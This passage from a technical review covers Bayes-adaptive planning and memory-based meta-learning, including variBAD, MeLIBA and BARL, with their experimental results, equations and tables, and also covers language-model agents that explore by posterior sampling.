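The largest gain, from 15% to 58%, occurred when the ice was less slippery than the planner assumed, so it is not evidence that the robust versions protect against dangerous surprises. They also did better than the ordinary search when the model was exactly right. With enough simulations, the ordinary search would find the best policy for that model, and planning for a more adverse model could not improve on it. The ordinary search had therefore run far too few simulations, and much of the robust versions' advantage may come from caution compensating for this. A third robust version, based on total variation distance, barely improved on the ordinary search, with 12% against 10% when the model was right.

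A second test, on when to exercise a stock option, shows the intended benefit more directly. The ordinary planner assumed the price was equally likely to rise or fall at each step. Its average reward dropped from about 5 to nearly zero when the true probability of a rise was 0.8. The robust versions earned steadier rewards across the whole range of probabilities.

Dam and colleagues call their own formulation overly conservative. Suppose a driver yields 90% of the time and the planner allows for an error of 15 percentage points. In the worst case the driver yields only 75% of the time, and going through the junction loses 0.25 on average, so the planner waits. At the true rate, going would gain 0.5 on average. Further meetings with the driver do not change the decision, because the permitted error stays at 15 points until someone reduces it. A Bayes-adaptive planner becomes more certain with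 every meeting, and it can count what it expects to learn as a reason to go.

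## Can a trained network replace the search?

The planners described so far run a new search for every action. If an agent will face many environments that fit the same prior, its designers can do the heavy computation once, in advance, by training a neural network with memory on simulated environments drawn from that prior. The trained network then chooses each action with one quick calculation and no search. Researchers call this memory-based meta-learning.

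### Training on the prior

Each training episode begins with an empty memory and a new environment T, drawn from the prior p(T). The network receives the states, the rewards and its own past actions, but never T. After a batch of episodes, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the average return. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the agent can learn about a new environment only through its memory.

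If π(a | h) is the network's probability of taking action a after history h, training tries to maximize

J(π) = ∫ p(T) E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, T ] dT

From a given starting state, a particular sequence of states and actions has the probability

∫ p(T) Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) dT = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) T⁺(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

The factors π(a | h) can be moved outside the integral because T is not an input to the network, and the rest follows from the chain-rule argument given earlier for the BAMDP. J(π) is therefore the expected return in the BAMDP, and a network that maximizes it is Bayes-optimal.

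In the two-arm problem with two pulls, for instance, the unknown arm's payout probability averages 2/3 across the training episodes in which its first pull pays out and 1/3 across those in which it doesn't. Staying after a payout and switching after a failure therefore earns more reward, so training can lead the network to the optimal policy even though it never computes a Beta distribution.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that drawing the environment at the start of an episode is the same technique as root sampling. Among training episodes that share a history, the environments are distributed according to the posterior given that history, as they are in BAMCP's simulations. But BAMCP draws its models from the posterior at the agent's current hyperstate, while training draws them from the prior and must prepare the network for every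 history that might follow.

The training signal also matters. Ortega and colleagues explain that a network trained to imitate an expert who knows each environment becomes a posterior-sampling agent. When the history gives the unknown arm a Beta(1,3) posterior, that arm is better than a safe arm with reward 0.5 in one environment out of eight. The expert pulls it only in those environments, so the network learns to pull it with probability 1/8. To become Bayes-optimal, the network must learn from its own rewards, which is considerably harder.

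### How close trained agents come

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on problems with known solutions. In ten prediction tasks, a network gave probabilities for the next observation, such as a coin toss. In four bandit tasks, it chose between two arms, with rewards discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. Episodes lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten networks for each task, using 10 million training steps for prediction and 100 million for bandits.

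The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian reference agents. Mikulik and colleagues also compared how the two kinds of agent store information. A Bayesian coin predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state, but a network may store the two sequences differently. The researchers could translate the networks' memory into the Bayesian agents' counts and recover nearly the same outputs, but the reverse translation was not always accurate. Networks that saw only a short window of past observations did much worse.

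The networks are tested against exact Bayesian answers in the prediction tasks, but against Gittins indices in the bandit task. Those indices are optimal when the pulls go on forever, while these episodes stop after 20. The best choice can depend on how many pulls remain, as it did at Beta(1,2) in the earlier example. The loss in reward from using the indices is probably small, but a network that closely matches them is not necessarily optimal. For arms with rewards of 0 or 1, dynamic programming could have given the true optimum, because 20 pulls allow only 10,626 combinations of the four counts. The network needed five million practice episodes for the same small problem, so training is worthwhile only where exact calculation is infeasible.

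### variBAD

A network trained only on rewards, as in the 2016 method RL², has to learn from those rewards what to remember. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) adds a separate training task that teaches the network to represent a belief.

Their method describes each environment by a short vector m, with five numbers in their experiments. Nobody tells the agent what these numbers mean. At every step, it does the following:

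1. A recurrent network, the encoder, reads the latest action, reward and state and updates its memory.
2. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in m. Together they define an approximate posterior q(m | h).
3. A second network, the policy, receives the environment's state s together with μ and σ, and selects an action.

The triple (s, μ, σ) takes the place of a hyperstate. The policy receives the spread of the belief as well as its center, so it can act differently when the belief is uncertain. If it received only one sampled m, it would behave more like a posterior-sampling agent.

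During training, a third network, the decoder, uses m to predict the rewards and states of the whole episode, including steps that the encoder has not yet seen. The encoder and decoder learn by maximizing, at each step t,

E[ log p(states and rewards of the episode | m, actions) ] − KL( q(m | hₜ) ‖ q(m | hₜ₋₁) )

where the expectation is over m drawn from q(m | hₜ). The first term favors beliefs that lead to good predictions. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to penalize changes in the belief that do not improve the predictions enough. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy at the same time. After training, the agent uses only the encoder and the policy.

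Zintgraf and colleagues tested variBAD on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal that stayed in the same place throughout each run. They trained it on runs of four 15-step episodes and tested it on runs of six. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode on, performs as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode, and posterior sampling in the sixth. Of 20 variBAD networks, four learned exactly the Bayes-optimal behavior and the others came very close. The RL² networks also came close, but none was exactly optimal.

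VariBAD also worked on simulated robots, whose continuous movements make tree search difficult. In one task, a robot had to learn from its rewards whether to run forwards or backwards. VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode of 200 steps, while PEARL, a method similar to posterior sampling, performed well only from the third episode. This task tests control more than belief, because the unknown has only two possible values. Later work has kept the basic design. For example, *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on variBAD with a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

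### Learning to read other agents

The same training works when the unknown is another agent's policy. Each episode then starts with a policy drawn from a prior, instead of transition probabilities. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) presents a version called MeLIBA, whose decoder predicts the other agent's future actions. MeLIBA's belief covers a permanent part, which plays the role of a type, and a changing part, which can record what the other agent remembers.

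One test of MeLIBA used 13 rounds of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. Going straight earns 8 points if the other driver swerves. The opponent swerves only after the agent has swerved one, two or three times in a row, depending on the opponent's type. The best plan is to swerve until the opponent does, which reveals its type, and then to swerve just often enough to make it swerve again. MeLIBA and RL² both learned this plan. A version of MeLIBA without the part of its opponent model that changes during play did not, because it had no good way to represent an opponent that counts the agent's swerves.

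In a larger game, the agent collected colored coins with a partner who preferred certain colors. MeLIBA scored about 10, RL² scored 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt scored 1.3. Adding the prediction task therefore helped when rewards alone gave little information about the partner. MeLIBA does not need to keep a list of types while it acts, but someone still has to supply the policies it trains against, and Zintgraf and colleagues wrote three by hand for each game.

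### What the network gives up

Zintgraf and colleagues estimate that training variBAD on the running robot took about 48 hours. In that time, BAMCP could choose about 115,000 actions at 1.5 seconds each, the limit in the 2012 maze experiment. That is enough for fewer than six maze runs. The comparison is rough because the tasks and computers differ, but it suggests that training soon saves time for an agent that acts often, as long as the prior stays the same.

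If the prior changes, the network needs more training. Suppose a network trained on the considerate and pushy drivers from the earlier example meets the driver who yields 60% of the time. A Bayesian planner with only those two types also goes wrong, but its designers can add a flexible type and use it in the next search. The network may also respond differently from that planner. Under the training prior, 60 yields in 100 meetings occur about once in 10¹⁵ episodes, so training has not shaped the network's response to them.

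Zintgraf and colleagues warn that in environments outside the training distribution, variBAD's inference will be wrong and its policy will be unable to interpret the resulting belief. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that a problem remains even if training succeeds perfectly, because a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if it knew how uncertain they were. The paper proposes training agents to recognize when they lack knowledge and act differently. Another response is to widen the training distribution. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this approach up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which trained on a vast range of simulated tasks.

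Even within the distribution, training gives little weight to rare environments. An environment with a prior probability of 0.1% supplies 0.1% of the episodes, so failing there barely lowers the network's average return. Once the evidence pointed to that environment, BAMCP would sample it for most of its simulations, however low its prior probability.

More time per action doesn't improve the network's choice, whereas BAMCP approaches the Bayes-optimal value as it runs more simulations. VariBAD has no comparable guarantee, and training it longer doesn't always help. On a walking robot with randomly varied physical properties, its performance declined in the second half of training, so Zintgraf and colleagues reported results for the network from the halfway point. But BAMCP's guarantee is little help in problems that would need more simulations than is feasible to run.

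In the bandit where the agent pays a fee to see its rewards, training can also fail in the same way as search. The network can learn how to use the rewards it sees only from episodes in which it has paid the fee, and until it has learned this, training makes it less likely to pay.

### Language models that revise their beliefs

A language model trained on many tasks already has something like a prior and can read its entire history before each step, but it may still explore poorly. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained only to complete tasks explore narrowly and repetitively, which hurts their performance in unfamiliar environments. To address this, the paper adds training episodes with a separate reward for discovering important places and objects. As with an exploration bonus, the agent can also earn this reward for discoveries that would not change any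 later decision.

In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the Bayes-adaptive objective to train models on mathematics problems. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning can reach its highest training score by memorizing answers, so it does not encourage a model to test an idea and backtrack. In one experiment, a model limited to 32 tokens per response learned to skip its reasoning. It matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens but did poorly on new problems.

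Their method, BARL, samples five solutions to each training problem and treats each final answer, along with the correct one, as a hypothesis. It scores a reasoning step by

Σᵢ Qᵢ × bᵢ × Πₜ exp(−β |rₜ − rᵢₜ|)

after rescaling the weights to sum to 1. Qᵢ is the value of the step if answer i is correct, and bᵢ is the model's current probability of giving that answer. The last factor compares the actual reward for each earlier step with the reward that hypothesis i predicts. With β = 1, the value in the experiments, a gap of 0.4 on one step multiplies the weight of that hypothesis by 0.67.

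The table shows average percent accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. GRPO is a standard method that rewards correct answers. The "progress" method also rewards steps that make the correct answer more likely.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

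Averaged over three training runs, BARL scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than the better of the two methods it was compared with. Its advantage in computation was larger. On the smallest model, it solved problems with up to 39% fewer tokens than the progress method and up to 50% fewer than GRPO.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that an adaptive policy can do exponentially better than a fixed one. In their example, four answers are equally likely to be right. A fixed policy finds the right one a quarter of the time, while an adaptive policy tries them in turn until it succeeds. But the adaptive policy needs a reward signal that indicates when an answer is wrong. A model solving a new mathematics problem gets no such signal and has to evaluate its own answers, so the theorem does not explain the gains in the table.

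A toy experiment has a similar limitation. The model had to output the same symbol three times in a row, and the rewarded symbol was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. The model given ordinary training failed the test, and the model trained with BARL passed. But BARL's hypotheses already included three 2s, so its training had rewarded trying them. The experiment shows the value of having a prior that covers the test, and ordinary training had no such prior.

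The trained models' visible reasoning is weak evidence of how well they explore. The untrained model backtracked more often than the BARL model but solved fewer problems. *ECHO* (2026) also cautions that visible reasoning does not reliably show how well a model reasons.

Another approach has the language model carry out a known algorithm without changing the model's weights. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) does this with posterior sampling. One model writes a plausible guess about the environment, another acts as if the guess were true, and a third revises a written summary of what the agent knows and how sure it is. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes this verbal "posterior" as giving up statistical rigor to make the method practical.

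On a five-armed bandit with 100 pulls, the method had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, but only when the researchers raised the randomness of the guesses. At lower settings, it often stuck with whichever arm had done best so far. On a three-state river where the agent had to swim against the current, GPT-4o failed to keep track of the probabilities, while o1-mini matched the classic algorithm. On a longer river, planning problems returned. These failures date from early 2025 and may not apply to current models, since both models are now far behind the best available.

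The method also explored better than other language-model agents in Wordle, where the agent has six attempts to find a five-letter word. But posterior sampling has a weakness here that better models would not remove. Suppose the remaining candidates are *light*, *night*, *might*, *fight*, *sight* and *right*, with three attempts left. Posterior sampling guesses one candidate per attempt, so it succeeds half the time. In the version that Arumugam and Griffiths used, guesses need not be real words, so an agent that plans to gain information can enter L, N, M, F, S. The feedback identifies the word, and the agent wins on the next attempt.

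In September 2026, *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* described an optimizer that improves the software around AI agents and keeps its beliefs in a written document. It predicts the effect of each edit to the software, observes the result and corrects the document. The optimizer outperformed a version without the document on five benchmarks, and a separate model made better predictions after reading it. The method uses the Bayes-adaptive framing but does not explicitly search over how future evidence would change the document.

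### Putting the search back

A trained network can also serve as the model inside a search. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions*, did this for simulated robots, using only recorded data. Their planner, I-TAP, compresses each observation and the next three actions into a few symbols. A transformer learns to predict the next symbols from the last 18 steps of history, and a PUCT search plans over those symbols.

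Each simulated step becomes part of the history for the next prediction. If the transformer's predictions were exact, the search would therefore sample from T⁺, as BA-UCT does, with a pass through the network replacing the belief update. This lets the search update beliefs inside the tree even when no formula for the posterior exists.

In the main tests, hidden forces of varying strength pushed a hopping or walking robot. The table compares I-TAP with L-MAP, which searches with a model given only the current state, and with Decision Transformer, which uses the history but does not search. A score of 100 means expert performance.

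| Recorded data | Strength of forces | I-TAP | L-MAP | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | In training data | 98.5 | 93.0 | 69.9 |
| Medium and expert | New | 90.6 | 85.7 | 62.8 |
| Medium | In training data | 71.3 | 63.5 | 51.1 |
| Medium | New | 66.4 | 62.5 | 48.1 |
| Mixed practice data | In training data | 76.5 | 70.7 | 41.5 |
| Mixed practice data | New | 70.7 | 65.4 | 38.9 |

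I-TAP kept its lead at new strengths, some beyond the training range. These tests change only the size of a familiar disturbance, so they are weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of environment. The three methods also differ in more than search and memory, so removing the search from I-TAP itself is a cleaner test. Doing so lowered its scores, especially when the forces were strong. Memory mattered most when the agent could not see everything. On tasks with a robotic hand, I-TAP's average lead over L-MAP grew from about 3 points to 11 when Luo and colleagues hid part of the target's position.

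Search and memory could partly replace each other. I-TAP did as well with 18 steps of history and a deeper search as with 36 steps and a shallower search. In the deepest searches, a decision took about 0.09 seconds with 3 steps of history and 0.35 seconds with 36. More search can correct a poor choice by the network, but not errors in its predictions. Evidence older than the history window no longer affects the plan.
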